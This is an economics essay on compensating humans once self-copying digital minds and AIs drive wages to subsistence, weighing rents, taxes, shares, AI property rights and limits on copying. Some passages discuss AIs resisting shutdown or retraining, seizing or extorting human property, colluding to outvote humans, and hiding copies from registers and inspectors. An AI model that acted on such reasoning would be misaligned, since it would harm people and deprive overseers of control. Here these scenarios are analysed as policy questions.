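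A charge on the dam is safer than a debt owed by particular minds. If each of the original 1,000 owed the humans 1.2 a year, they could give the dam to new copies who owed nothing and then default. To discourage default on loans to uploads, Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once, though the law would have to allow both. Collecting a charge on the dam doesn't require knowing who copied whom.

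Humans could also demand the full price before handing over the dam. At 5 percent interest, 1,200 a year for ever is worth 24,000, or 24 times what the digital minds originally earned in a year. The digital minds would have to borrow that sum, and the lender would probably want first claim on the dam's income. The lender would then hold that claim instead of the humans, who would already have their money.

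A fixed charge could lose value if copying makes land and energy more expensive. If energy prices doubled, humans would need 2,400 to buy the energy that 1,200 used to buy. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest an income for humans that keeps pace with the prices of scarce resources. The dam could probably support a charge that rises with prices, since its income would rise with the price of energy.

### Costless and costly redistribution

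Korinek and Stiglitz argue more generally that a technology that replaces workers can benefit everyone if markets work well and redistribution costs nothing, because the technology increases output and the larger total can be divided so that each person has more than before. But the winners may not agree to such a division. Workers who expect no compensation have good reason to resist the technology, as the Luddites did with textile machinery in England.

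If redistribution is costly, there may be no division that leaves everyone better off, because the winners may give up more than the losers receive. Suppose 40 percent of what the digital minds pay is wasted before it reaches the humans. The digital minds would then have to give up 2,000 to deliver 1,200, and 2,000 is everything they gained from the dam. If the waste were any greater, one side would have to lose.

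Korinek and Stiglitz think the costs of redistribution are probably low enough for everyone to gain. Governments can use tools besides taxes, such as shorter patents, and choose the cheapest combination. But copying can make redistribution costly even if the tax system wastes nothing. Suppose digital minds have a total income of 3,000 and each needs 1 to keep running. If there are 1,000 minds, they can pay humans out of the 2,000 left over. Once copying has raised their number to 3,000, nothing is left over, and every 1 paid to humans means shutting down one mind.

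Korinek and Stiglitz also describe an ideal market in which people insure themselves before anyone knows who will gain from an invention. The winners would then compensate the losers under a contract, with no need for redistribution. But such insurance is cheap only while the invention seems unlikely, when nobody can describe it well enough to write the contract. Insuring workers against AI would now be expensive because the risk is real. They are also sceptical of innovators who promise to support workers later, once they are rich enough. For digital minds, this leaves a limited period to arrange payment to humans, after people understand the technology but before the copying uses up the gains.

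### Hanson's tax on copies

In 1994, Hanson expected that voters threatened by falling wages might demand a ban on uploading or copying. He advised politicians to tax uploads and copies instead, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads. He thought a ban would only delay uploads, since without strong international agreements some country would develop them anyway.

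In the dam example, a yearly tax of two thirds of a unit on each digital mind would eventually raise the full 1,200. Each mind would then need 1.67 a year to cover its running costs and the tax, so copying would stop at 1,800 minds. But while there were still only 1,000 minds, the tax would raise 667, so the humans would have to wait for the full amount. If the government taxed each new copy only once, revenue would stop when the population stopped growing, while the humans would go on losing 1,200 a year.

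Hanson warns that it may be hard to identify the losers. The dam's former owners are easy to find, but a lawyer whose wages fall may also own shares in a company that lends to uploads, and be richer overall. A government could avoid the problem by paying everyone the same, but if the loss of 1,200 were split evenly among a quarter of humans, equal payments large enough to cover it would cost 4,800, more than the digital minds' entire income. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend thinking about fairly broad groups, because almost any change leaves some individual worse off.

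Hanson also points out that political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everybody. If humans waited and relied on ordinary welfare programmes, they might even end up paying emulations. In Overcoming Bias' *Em Redistribution*, he notes that a typical emulation would be poorer, in purely financial terms, than the poorest human, so a system based on individual income would take from humans and give to emulations. A family of a million copies may be rich as a group, but governments have rarely taken money from large families to give to small ones. A government could allow for emulations' lower living costs, but Hanson thinks it might then encourage or even require humans who need aid to become emulations, because emulations would be cheaper to support.

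### Shares and taxes

Humans wouldn't need a tax on copies if they already owned enough of the assets that copying makes more valuable. Hanson imagines most people holding a similar mix of assets, including shares in companies that lend to uploads. If a large enough part of the uploads' wages went to repaying those loans, most humans would get richer even as their own wages fell. He suggests letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but worries that they might fail to do this and then demand that politicians fix the mistake.

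Korinek and Lockwood discuss ways to arrange this for everyone. A government could buy shares in AI companies through a public fund or give every citizen a stake. Companies could also adopt a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood like shares partly because nobody knows how much AI will change the economy, and payments from shares would rise and fall with AI's success.

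This could be a disadvantage for humans who need a definite amount. A 60 percent share of the dam's 2,000 a year would pay them 1,200. If the dam earned 3,000, they would get 1,800, but if it earned 1,000, they would get 600. A prior charge of 1,200 would give them the whole 1,000 in that case, though it would never pay more than 1,200. Shareholders also get only what is left after the company's expenses. If digital minds ran the company and treated the cost of new copies as an expense, there might be no profit to share.

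Delaying a tax on land or energy can do harm, even though the resource will still be there after the copying. Suppose the government waits until there are 3,000 digital minds and then takes 60 percent of the dam's output of 2,000. The dam produces as much as before, but 1,200 minds have to shut down. A late tax is much less harmful if human landowners have been receiving the rent, because they can pay the tax by spending less.

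This reverses the usual argument for surprise taxes, which is that they can't discourage investments people have already made. Korinek and Lockwood still consider a surprise tax on capital impractical, since investors may see it as expropriation and expect the government to do it again. With copying, the surprise causes the harm, because digital minds that know about a tax on the dam in advance make fewer copies, and nobody has to shut down when it takes effect.

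A tax on copies' wages is the least reliable source of payment. After the copying, a copy that earns 1 and costs 1 to run has nothing to spare, so a tax that exempts running costs raises nothing, and a tax without that exemption leaves the copy unable to pay for its hardware. If the tax exists before the copying, copying stops while wages are still high enough to cover both the tax and running costs, so the government collects some money. But landowners then receive less rent because fewer copies work on their land, as with the electricity tax in the square-root model.

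Korinek and Lockwood find that revenue from taxing human wages is also limited because those wages may be a small share of output. If wages are two thirds of output and willingness to work responds moderately to pay (an elasticity of 0.5), their formula gives a maximum revenue of 50 percent of output. If wages are only 5 percent of output, the maximum is just under 5 percent. Copies' wages can be a much larger share of output and still yield no tax revenue.

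## Would humans keep the assets that pay them?

In the model with one unit of land, the 250,000 copies spend their whole income on hardware, so they could work on the land for centuries without buying any of it. Humans would lose the land only if they sold it to somebody richer or somebody took it from them.

Copies can save money until their wages fall to subsistence. With 40,000 of them on the land, they together have 60 a year left after covering their running costs. The land then earns 100 a year and might sell for 20 times that, or 2,000. If a chip shortage held the number of copies at 40,000 for ten years, they could save 600 and buy 30 percent of the land. If their number stayed there for only a month, they could save just 5. Slow copying keeps wages up, but it also gives digital minds more time to buy land.

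Some digital minds might still save after ordinary wages had fallen to subsistence. Korinek suggests that sufficiently intelligent machines could collect "agency rents", or income beyond what it costs to run them. He sees technology companies as forerunners of such machines because they build up wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. These companies also spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves, including 20 billion dollars on server farms in 2018, according to the Darden School of Business. A digital mind running such a company might buy land even if ordinary copies never could.

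### Reasons to respect human property

Hanson considers what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital. He compares this to short people killing all the tall people tonight. Most societies contain groups that could take over by force if they coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people would worry that another group, such as blond people, might be targeted next, and some of them have close friends who are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their masters. Hanson therefore wants uploads to live among humans and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warns against banishing uploads to space, owning them or taxing them especially heavily.

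His comparison leaves out a difference in wealth. Short people own about as much as tall people, so they would lose a lot if property became insecure. Copies at subsistence own almost nothing, while humans own the land.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that AIs should have some of the rights that corporations already have. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has good reason to resist. This puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would lose less by staying at peace.

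Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could end the conflict with AIs by promising never to shut them down, because nobody could guarantee that humans would keep the promise as AIs improved. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, since after a serious breach there would be nobody left to sue. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell humans a cancer cure in return for computing power, and a long series of such deals would be worth more to both sides than a victory that ended them.

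Copying could weaken this incentive, because copies at subsistence gain only enough from trade to stay alive. If the 250,000 copies seized the rent of 250 and shared it equally, each copy's income would double from 0.001 to 0.002. But a war might cut off their electricity, and copies with no savings wouldn't last long without it.

### Barnett's case for AI freedoms

Barnett recommends similar rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He imagines an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it stole, humans might deactivate it, and it would make no more paperclips, whereas if it could own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. He thinks most AIs would gain more from trade than from crime, even if their goals had nothing to do with human welfare.

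He also argues that humans could get richer even when resources are limited. If property is secure, a new mind has to pay for what it uses, and scarcity makes further minds less profitable. Trade and innovation raise total output, so humans can own a shrinking share of the world's wealth and still have more than before. In the land model, for example, each new copy raises the landowners' rent until another copy could no longer cover its costs. One reader objected that people who create a mind may leave society to pay for it later. This objection is good if every copy can claim a basic income, but weaker if copies have to support themselves.

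The most persistent critic in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* compares Barnett's proposal to giving burglars money so that they won't have to break in. The critic argues that an AI that wants something the law forbids will look for ways to get it, whatever the law allows. The critic thinks property law works among humans because nearly all of them badly want to fit in with their culture, and they are willing to punish the 1 percent or so who are sociopaths. In a society where 99 percent were sociopaths, the police officers, judges and tax inspectors would look for chances to steal too. AIs might even agree among themselves to take everything humans own.

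Barnett replied that people mostly avoid crime because it doesn't benefit them, and that customs such as honouring contracts spread because they work. He argued that AIs with similar problems should adopt similar customs, and that they might also want to protect weaker minds, since each generation of AIs will be weaker than the next. He doesn't expect AIs to attack humans who have lost most of their influence, because they would have little reason to, just as few people today have reason to fight hunter-gatherers.

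The last of these arguments doesn't apply to human landlords. Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans, but if humans collected half of the economy's output, robbing them would be very profitable. Barnett's argument about customs is more convincing for emulations than for AIs that engineers design from scratch. Emulations would start with their human originals' wish to fit in, though selection might gradually weaken it, while AIs designed from scratch might never have that wish.

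Barnett accepts that AIs might extort some wealth from humans, but thinks humans would still be better off than if nobody had built AIs. In the land model, humans could give up 150 of their 250 a year and still be fully compensated. The critic worries that an AI that succeeded once could return with a larger demand.

### A vote to share out the rent

Digital minds could also take the rent legally. Copies would outnumber humans by 250 to 1, so if every copy had a vote, they could pass a law dividing the rent among themselves. The gain wouldn't last if new copies were entitled to a share, but the existing copies could exclude them.

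Poor majorities don't always vote this way. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold. The poorer half own 1 percent, although they have about as many votes as the richer half. But those voters may hope to own more shares one day, and a copy living at subsistence has no such prospect.

Humans could refuse to give copies the vote. One of Barnett's readers doubts that this would last, because a fast-growing population with some rights would press for more and gain the influence to get them. On this view, giving copies the property rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend for the sake of peace could eventually lead to humans losing legal protection for their own property.

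Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some political power after their work loses its value, because people who can cause enough destruction are hard to ignore. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay. A commenter on their essay replies that engineered viruses endanger humans far more than they endanger a government that runs on machines. Such a government might conclude that a large, free human population is too dangerous to keep.

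Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the people who enforced property rights in the past weren't always the most intelligent. Humans could threaten to switch off the computers that AIs run on, at least while the two were fairly close in intelligence. If the gap became too large, humans might have no more control over their property than a two-year-old has among adults.

### Korinek's long-run proposition

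Humans could lose out even if everyone obeyed the law. In his 2018 slides, Korinek finds that human numbers and wages fall towards zero as machines improve, unless one of three exceptions applies. He calls this the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population".

The fall in wages follows from the production function that he uses as an example, in which human and machine labour are interchangeable. Competition holds a machine's wage at its subsistence cost, *sₘ*. A human who does *Aₕ/Aₘ* times as much work as a machine therefore earns

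*human wage = (Aₕ/Aₘ) × sₘ*

If machine productivity *Aₘ* doubles, the human wage halves. It falls towards zero even if humans own all the land.

The fall in population depends on who owns the land. In the square-root version of the model, rent equals *Aₘ*/(4*sₘ*), so it doubles whenever machine productivity does. Humans who kept all the land would get richer while their wages vanished. Even if they kept only 40 percent, they would collect 100 a year in rent at first and more as machines improved. In this simple version, the human population dies out only if its share of the land keeps shrinking.

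Korinek equates his first exception, in which humans stay at the human maximum, with AIs having no property rights. But humans would also keep the rent if AIs had property rights but no savings, which is why the agency rents of a few rich machines matter so much.

Humans would also survive if AIs had no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human goods. Machines that lived in orbit and ran on sunlight, for example, might have no use for farmland. Korinek and Stiglitz think the early years might be a little like this, since most of the scarce inputs AIs needed, such as silicon, would be of little use to humans. Competition for land and energy would come later. Energy need not run short soon, because humans consume only about 0.1 percent of the energy the Earth receives from the sun.

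In the remaining exception, AIs need some good that only human labour can make. Salib and Goldstein rely on a weaker version of this idea. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The two answered that it would depend partly on whether humans kept an advantage, even if only a comparative one, in producing some goods. Humans have a comparative advantage in the tasks at which they are least outmatched. AIs can gain by buying that work from humans even if AIs could do it better themselves, but the wage may not be enough to live on.

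Korinek and Stiglitz don't expect the decline to involve mass starvation. As land and energy became more expensive, more people might decide they couldn't give children enough space, education or prospects, and the population would shrink over generations.

### Landowners, sellers and heirs

Many people have no assets that copying would make more valuable. Trammell and Patel say that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Property, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

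A home is a poor substitute for the land in the model. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and an automated economy would have little use for either. A homeowner might therefore face higher energy prices without receiving much rent.

People who do own land or energy might sell it. Korinek and Stiglitz think humans may be less patient than AIs. Suppose a human owns a thousandth of the land, which pays her 0.25 a year. If she discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the land is worth 2.5 to her. A digital mind that discounts at 5 percent values it at 5, so both would gain from a sale at 4. If she invested the money at 5 percent, she would still have 0.2 a year, twice what she needs. But if she spent 0.25 a year without investing the rest, the money would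 run out after 16 years and her children would inherit nothing.

Hanson argues, however, that if fast uploads can increase their wealth as quickly as they think, interest rates will rise and slower humans will have a stronger reason to save. An impatient person might still sell their assets, but would give up a higher income.

The other reason to sell, according to Korinek and Stiglitz, is that superintelligent AIs could earn more from the same land or energy and so outbid any human buyer. But the owner could collect some of that extra return by leasing the land instead, and she wouldn't have to find another safe investment.

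Even families that never sold their property could become poor by dividing it among too many heirs. If the thousand landowners' families grew by 1 percent a year while rent stayed at 250, each person's share of the rent would fall below 0.1 after about 92 years. Halving the running cost of copies would double the rent and postpone this by about 70 years.

*Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes, quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which most humans have become idle rentiers who barely get by on savings or state subsidies. They are surrounded by anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and other marvels that they generally can't afford. *Superintelligence 18* calls this possible but not especially likely, and argues that humans would do well if they had some capital, didn't lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and didn't multiply too much. But all three conditions would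 have to hold for a very long time, and anyone born without capital wouldn't meet the first.

Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. This would help people born with nothing, but it would also give every new child a claim on public money. They note that if governments capped inequality, the families with the most children could end up with most of the wealth. A basic income for copies would create the same problem, but faster, because human populations take generations to grow.

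### Barring humans from selling

Korinek and Stiglitz propose forbidding humans to transfer their land and other fixed factors to AIs, creating a human "reservation" where people could keep using what they owned however expensive it became. This ban wouldn't secure their energy supply, because people use energy up. They would also need a permanent right to a certain amount of energy every year.

If humans reserved a tenth of the land in the model for their own use, the rent from the rest would be 225 instead of 250, which is still more than twice what they need. They could also keep the title to all the land and lease most of it to copies. The law would then have to restrict long leases with the rent paid in advance, because a 99-year lease of that kind is almost a sale. It would also have to restrict loans against the land, since a lender could take the land if the owner didn't repay.

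The ban would frustrate the impatient owner who wanted 4 now, and would mainly benefit her descendants. Trammell and Patel discuss a milder restriction, a limit on how quickly people may spend their wealth. Social security is a partial precedent, since people can't withdraw it while they are young. A spending limit would let the owner sell her land and buy something better, but stop her from using up the proceeds.

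Neither restriction helps people who own nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz's alternative, an income that keeps pace with the prices of land and energy, could cover everyone. This income would partly protect the rentiers in Bostrom's scenario from rising costs, but they would depend on whoever paid it. Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that all these remedies assume AIs won't use their power to override property rights.

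### Law and public funds

If the law stays as it is, the companies that own AIs will own what the AIs earn. The surplus will go to those companies' shareholders and the owners of scarce inputs, and most people will get little of it without new taxes. If AIs gain property rights, they will keep what they earn above their running costs. Copying would push the earnings of ordinary copies down almost to those costs, but AIs with scarce skills could own more each year.

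Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that humans would be better off anyway, because free workers produce more. The article cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18 percent. If AIs with rights consumed half of all resources, humans would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been with unfree AIs. If rights raised growth from 5 to 10 percent a year, this would take about 15 years.

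The argument works only if the AIs' share stops growing. If the human share kept halving every 15 years, faster growth would only just make up for it. The evidence from serfdom is also weak for digital minds. Serfs shirked because they couldn't keep what they produced, but an owner of digital minds could copy whichever ones worked hardest without pay. To address inequality, the article proposes taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs own them.

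Opponents of AI rights want to rule them out in advance. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Harari called at Davos for a global ban on legal personhood for AI. A coalition of labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers made the same demand in its Pro-Human AI Declaration. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that legal rights might prevent humans from shutting down dangerous systems. A ban would put Korinek's first exception into law and keep the surplus with humans, but the owners of a few companies might receive nearly all of it.

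The newsletter also describes a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for an "Algorithmic Corporation", which would make it possible to identify the AI agent responsible for a harm. Ordinary corporations can own property, so the rules for this new kind would need to settle whether the AI or its human backers kept the profits.

A public wealth fund would spread ownership among humans before AIs could buy much. In the land model, a fund with 40 percent of the land would collect 100 a year, enough to compensate all thousand humans, including those who own no land. Korinek and Lockwood list such funds among the measures to take before AI replaces most work. They think broad ownership might also delay an economy in which AIs absorb most resources for their own purposes. If AIs did come to own most capital, corporate taxes could be a model for taxing it, because they already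 apply to legal entities that aren't human.

A fund would also have to keep buying new kinds of capital as they appear. The commenter who disagreed with Trammell and Patel about viruses expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because fast technological change creates new kinds of capital and AIs will be the first to know which ones to buy. Much of the growth may happen in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel. Small savers can rarely invest in these companies, but a large public fund could.

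Korinek and Lockwood also discuss Universal Basic Capital, which would give each person shares in AI companies. People could sell these shares and spend the money. A public fund that only pays dividends avoids this problem because nobody can sell a personal stake in it, but a single vote could redirect the whole fund to digital minds. If the law instead banned people from selling their individual shares, a digital majority would have to take the shares from each owner, and courts might be more willing to prevent that than the redirection of a public fund.

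## Would copying have to be limited, and could it be?

Humans who own the land can receive full compensation without any limit on copying, as long as copies live on what they earn. If every new copy can also draw on the money meant for humans, somebody has to limit either the number of copies or what each new copy can claim.

### When copies live on their wages

Suppose the government allows only 100,000 copies on the one unit of land, instead of the 250,000 that would otherwise work there. Each copy then earns 0.00158 a year instead of 0.001, which just covers its running costs. The landowners' rent falls from 250 to 158.

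The landowners lose 92 under the cap, and the copies gain 58 of that. The other 34 is lost because the 150,000 copies that the cap prevents would have produced more than they cost to run. The landowners still have more than the 100 they need, but the cap makes them poorer without benefiting them, so the argument for it depends on the copies' standard of living.

A cap on copying would not work as a way to protect human wages. A human who does the same work as a copy needs 0.1 a year, and the wage is that high only if the land has just 25 workers, human or digital. Output would then be 5 a year instead of 500, for a population of a thousand humans. A cap also can't help where the rent is too small to compensate everyone, because unrestricted copying already makes the surplus as large as the land allows.

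### When each copy receives a payment

With a payment of 0.0005 to every copy, free copying continues until there are a million copies and the payments use up all the rent. A cap prevents this:

| Cap on copies | Wage | Wage plus payment | Rent | Total payments | Left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00158 | 0.00208 | 158 | 50 | 108 |
| 250,000 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
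| 490,000 | 0.00071 | 0.00121 | 350 | 245 | 105 |
| None | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

A cap of 250,000 leaves humans more than any other cap would, but the government doesn't have to find this number exactly. Any cap between about 76,000 and 524,000 leaves humans at least 100.

A cap also lets the government pay each copy more. Without one, humans are no longer fully compensated once the payment per copy exceeds 0.000436. With a cap of 160,000 copies, the government could pay each copy 0.000625 and still have 100 left for humans.

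In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". A welfare state for humans can go for generations without limiting family size, but digital minds could multiply fast enough to exhaust the same fund within months.

Economic growth wouldn't sustain the fund for compensating humans for long. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that grows only with the square of time. That rate would quadruple between the civilisation's hundredth and two hundredth years, while a population of digital minds that doubled every month would quadruple in two months.

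### Quotas

The most direct limit is a quota, under which the government authorises a certain number of copies and forbids the rest. Such a rule would be drastic for humans today, but Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Some would create enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would then restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits or by making parents post a bond.

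The example is a good argument that there could be reasons other than prejudice to limit digital minds. It doesn't settle which limit to choose, and a weakness of a fixed quota is that somebody has to revise it whenever hardware gets cheaper.

A minimum wage works much like a quota. If the law required employers to pay at least 0.00158, they would stop hiring at 100,000 copies, because the next one would add less than that to output. But unlike a quota, a minimum wage wouldn't stop anyone from making copies that live on public payments and never work.

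Rules could also restrict which minds people may copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the kinds of mind that society allows to exist, and a ban on reloading a saved copy that objected to being reloaded. These rules would protect the copies but do little for a public fund, since a billion copies could exhaust it just as easily whether they were contented or miserable.

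### Bonds

Under a bond requirement, whoever creates a copy must set money aside for it in advance. If the copy can't pay its running costs, that money covers them, so the public doesn't have to.

At 5 percent interest, a bond of 0.02 would cover a copy's running cost of 0.001 a year forever. If the copy supports itself, the bond is untouched and the creator can keep the interest. If the copy earns only 0.0008, the creator loses 0.0002 a year. People copying for profit would therefore stop at 250,000, where the wage equals the running cost, without the government having to choose a number.

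However, bonds for 250,000 copies would come to 5,000, as much as all the land is worth at the same interest rate. Creators would probably prefer insurance, since most copies would never need the money. But copies of the same lawyer are likely to all lose their income when a better lawyer arrives, and the insurer would have to support them all at once.

A bond could also fall short if the forecast of the copy's running costs is too low. If energy prices double, 0.02 covers half of what the copy needs. The copy might also want to run ten times faster, at about ten times the cost, so the law would have to specify what speed the bond guarantees.

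### Tradable permits

A government that wants a definite number of copies can issue that many permits and let people trade them. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed this for human births in 1964. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes his plan in full. Each girl approaching adulthood would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children. The unit would be the "deci-child", and a woman would need ten to have one legal child. People who wanted large families would buy from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts, and so on".

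Boulding thought that the rich would have many children and become poorer, while the poor would have few and become richer. De la Croix and Gosseries find that the outcome depends on the price of permits. In their model, raising a child takes a fixed share of a parent's working time, so children cost high earners more income, and poor parents have more of them. If permits are cheap, poor parents still have more children and buy permits from the rich. If permits are expensive enough, the cost is so great a burden for poor parents that they have fewer children than the rich and sell their spare permits.

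Humans who don't upload would have no use for a permit to run a copy, so they would always rent theirs out. Suppose the government divides 100,000 permits equally among the thousand humans. A copy earns 0.00158 a year and costs 0.001 to run, so a permit rents for 0.00058 a year, and a human with 100 permits collects 0.058. For someone without land, that is over half of the 0.1 they need. But the copies spend their extra wages on permits and are back at subsistence, so the cap raises their standard of living only if they hold the permits themselves.

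Permits are a wasteful way to pay landless humans, because they raise 58 but cost the landowners 92. A tax on the landowners' rent could raise the same 58 without reducing output.

Boulding's permits would also need a different form for digital minds. His permits keep a population steady because parents die and their children replace them. A digital mind may never die, and a copy can make its own copy within minutes. If each new copy received a permit to make one more, the population would never stop growing. The permit would therefore have to cover running a mind, and could be reused only when that mind shut down.

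Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and give their hardware to newer ones, and a scarcity of permits to run minds would add to it. An owner who wanted to run a newer accounting mind could get a permit most cheaply by shutting down the old one. Letting each mind own its permit would help, though a mind in debt might still have to sell it.

De la Croix and Gosseries describe a 1975 amendment to Boulding's plan, in which David Heer proposed that the government buy permits on the market to offset unlicensed births. The government could do the same to offset hidden copies that inspectors discover and copies that arrive from abroad.

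### Taxes and entry fees

A tax can produce the same number of copies as a cap. If each copy had to pay 0.00058 a year, copying would stop at 100,000, and the government would collect the 58 that permit holders would otherwise receive. Bostrom worries about a related problem, that competition will favour minds that hand over ever more of their thinking to specialised software until nothing conscious is left. He prefers a tax to a ban here, because a ban would also stop the most productive uses of such software, which a tax would leave in place.

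To protect a public fund, the government could charge each new copy a one-time fee equal to the cost of its future payments. At 5 percent interest, the fee for a payment of 0.0005 a year would be 0.01. If the first 250,000 copies are exempt, nobody profits from making another after that, because the fee cancels the payment.

An entry fee adjusts to cheaper hardware, which a quota doesn't. Suppose the running cost halves to 0.0005 while the payment stays the same:

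| Limit | Copies | Rent | Net cost of payments | Left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 250,000 | 250,000 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Entry fee of 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 125 | 375 |

With the fee, 750,000 new copies join, and the interest on their fees covers their payments. Humans gain 250 a year. The wage falls to 0.0005, so the original copies lose some income, but they still have twice what they need, compared with three times under the quota.

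A quota is safer than a fee if the government doesn't trust its own estimates. De la Croix and Gosseries note that permits fix the number directly, whereas a tax only changes the price and leaves the number up to people. If the fee were too low, the fund could become insolvent before anyone corrected the mistake.

### Dividing votes and benefits among copies

The government can also leave copying unrestricted and make copies share what their creator already has. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this for elections. They say that if people could duplicate themselves, nobody would want an election to depend on who could afford the most voting clones, so a creator might have to share one vote with every copy.

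Suppose the 250,000 copies in the model descend from 100 original minds. If all the copies of each original share one vote, they have 100 votes in total instead of 250,000, and making more copies gains them no extra votes.

Making new copies share their original's payment, as in the earlier case, protects the fund because copying doesn't increase the total it pays out. If a mind that receives 0.0005 makes nine copies, each of the ten gets 0.00005. The government doesn't have to set a quota, judge who deserves a permit or predict the price of hardware.

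Sharing a vote among copies also avoids some hard questions about which copies count as separate people. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could be a person even if it felt nothing, but that treating artificial and natural persons identically would be hard to justify, partly because their forms of personal identity differ. If copies share a vote, an election official needn't decide whether two nearly identical copies are one voter or two. If copies merge, their fractions of the vote can be added.

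This scheme is harder to apply to a company that designs a new mind, because the company has no vote to share. Bostrom and Shulman think that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest giving less political power to copies made illegally in large numbers, even if they matter as much morally as any other mind.

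The rule would be unfair to minds copied without their consent. A thief who made a thousand copies of a digital lawyer would leave her with almost no vote or payment. The law could exempt involuntary copying, but then people who wanted more votes would arrange to be copied and claim they hadn't consented.

Sharing is weakest as a safety net. If wages fell to 0.0009, a copy with a payment of 0.00005 couldn't cover its running costs, and a government rescue would restore the incentive to make copies. A bond works better here because the money for the copy has already been set aside. Bostrom and Shulman are therefore right that guaranteeing every mind its subsistence requires some control over who creates minds, although paying fixed shares from a fund does not.

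### Hidden copies

How hard a limit is to enforce depends on what a hidden copy can earn. With a cap of 100,000, a hidden copy earns 0.00158 and costs 0.001 to run, a profit of 58 percent before any cost of hiding it. The cap therefore holds only if hiding a copy raises its running cost by at least 58 percent. If hiding adds only 20 percent, people will hide 73,600 copies, and the wage of the legal copies will fall to 0.0012.

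The cap of 250,000 with a payment of 0.0005 is much easier to enforce. An unregistered copy gets no payment, and its wage of 0.001 only just covers its running cost, so nobody gains by hiding one. Cheats would instead try to register copies that aren't entitled to the money. The government would have to check the identity of everyone it pays, but it wouldn't have to search every computer in the country.

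Hanson told io9 that the further a minimum wage rose above the natural wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it by making hidden copies of themselves, and that enforcement might have to be draconian. In 1994 he had similarly argued that even a world government might fail to enforce a ban on uploading and copying, since people could use cryptography to hide it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would tie every AI agent to a legally responsible person, which could help with either kind of limit. Each copy of an agent would be registered when it was made, under a policy stating whether and how often each agent may replicate. Companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, and software would check an agent's authority each time the agent acted. The proposal is about liability for today's AI agents, and one open question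 is how to test it in practice.

A register can't be used to find copies that never deal with honest companies. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to replicate without access to data centres, so monitoring data centres might not be enough either.

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Besides limiting the number of copies, they want to prevent abuse, because somebody could imprison, torture or kill a digital mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing.

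Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind, to protect privacy. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so that the owner and the government could check what it did. But the owner would also need proof that the inspector running on the machine was using the published code. Bostrom and Shulman accept that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

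Hidden copies still need electricity. Hanson estimated in 1994 that a mind running about 260 times faster than a human might use 16 watts if it ran on a kind of mechanical nanocomputer that nobody has built. A thousand of these minds would draw 16 kilowatts, which a workshop could easily conceal, but a million would draw 16 megawatts, which the power company would notice. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to prevent a hidden population large enough to affect wages than to find every mistreated copy.

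Many digital minds would want some of this enforcement for their own protection. Hanson warns that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, they might make millions of copies and torture them into working as slaves. He expects uploads to be rather paranoid about security. But security against theft doesn't stop minds that want to copy themselves, which are the most likely to break a quota.

### Punishing illegal copying

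Shutting down an illegal copy punishes a mind for something its creator did. De la Croix and Gosseries face the same difficulty with unlicensed babies, and say that fines must not affect the children. Fining the creator of a digital mind may not work, because a creator living at subsistence has no money to pay the fine, which is another reason to collect a bond in advance.

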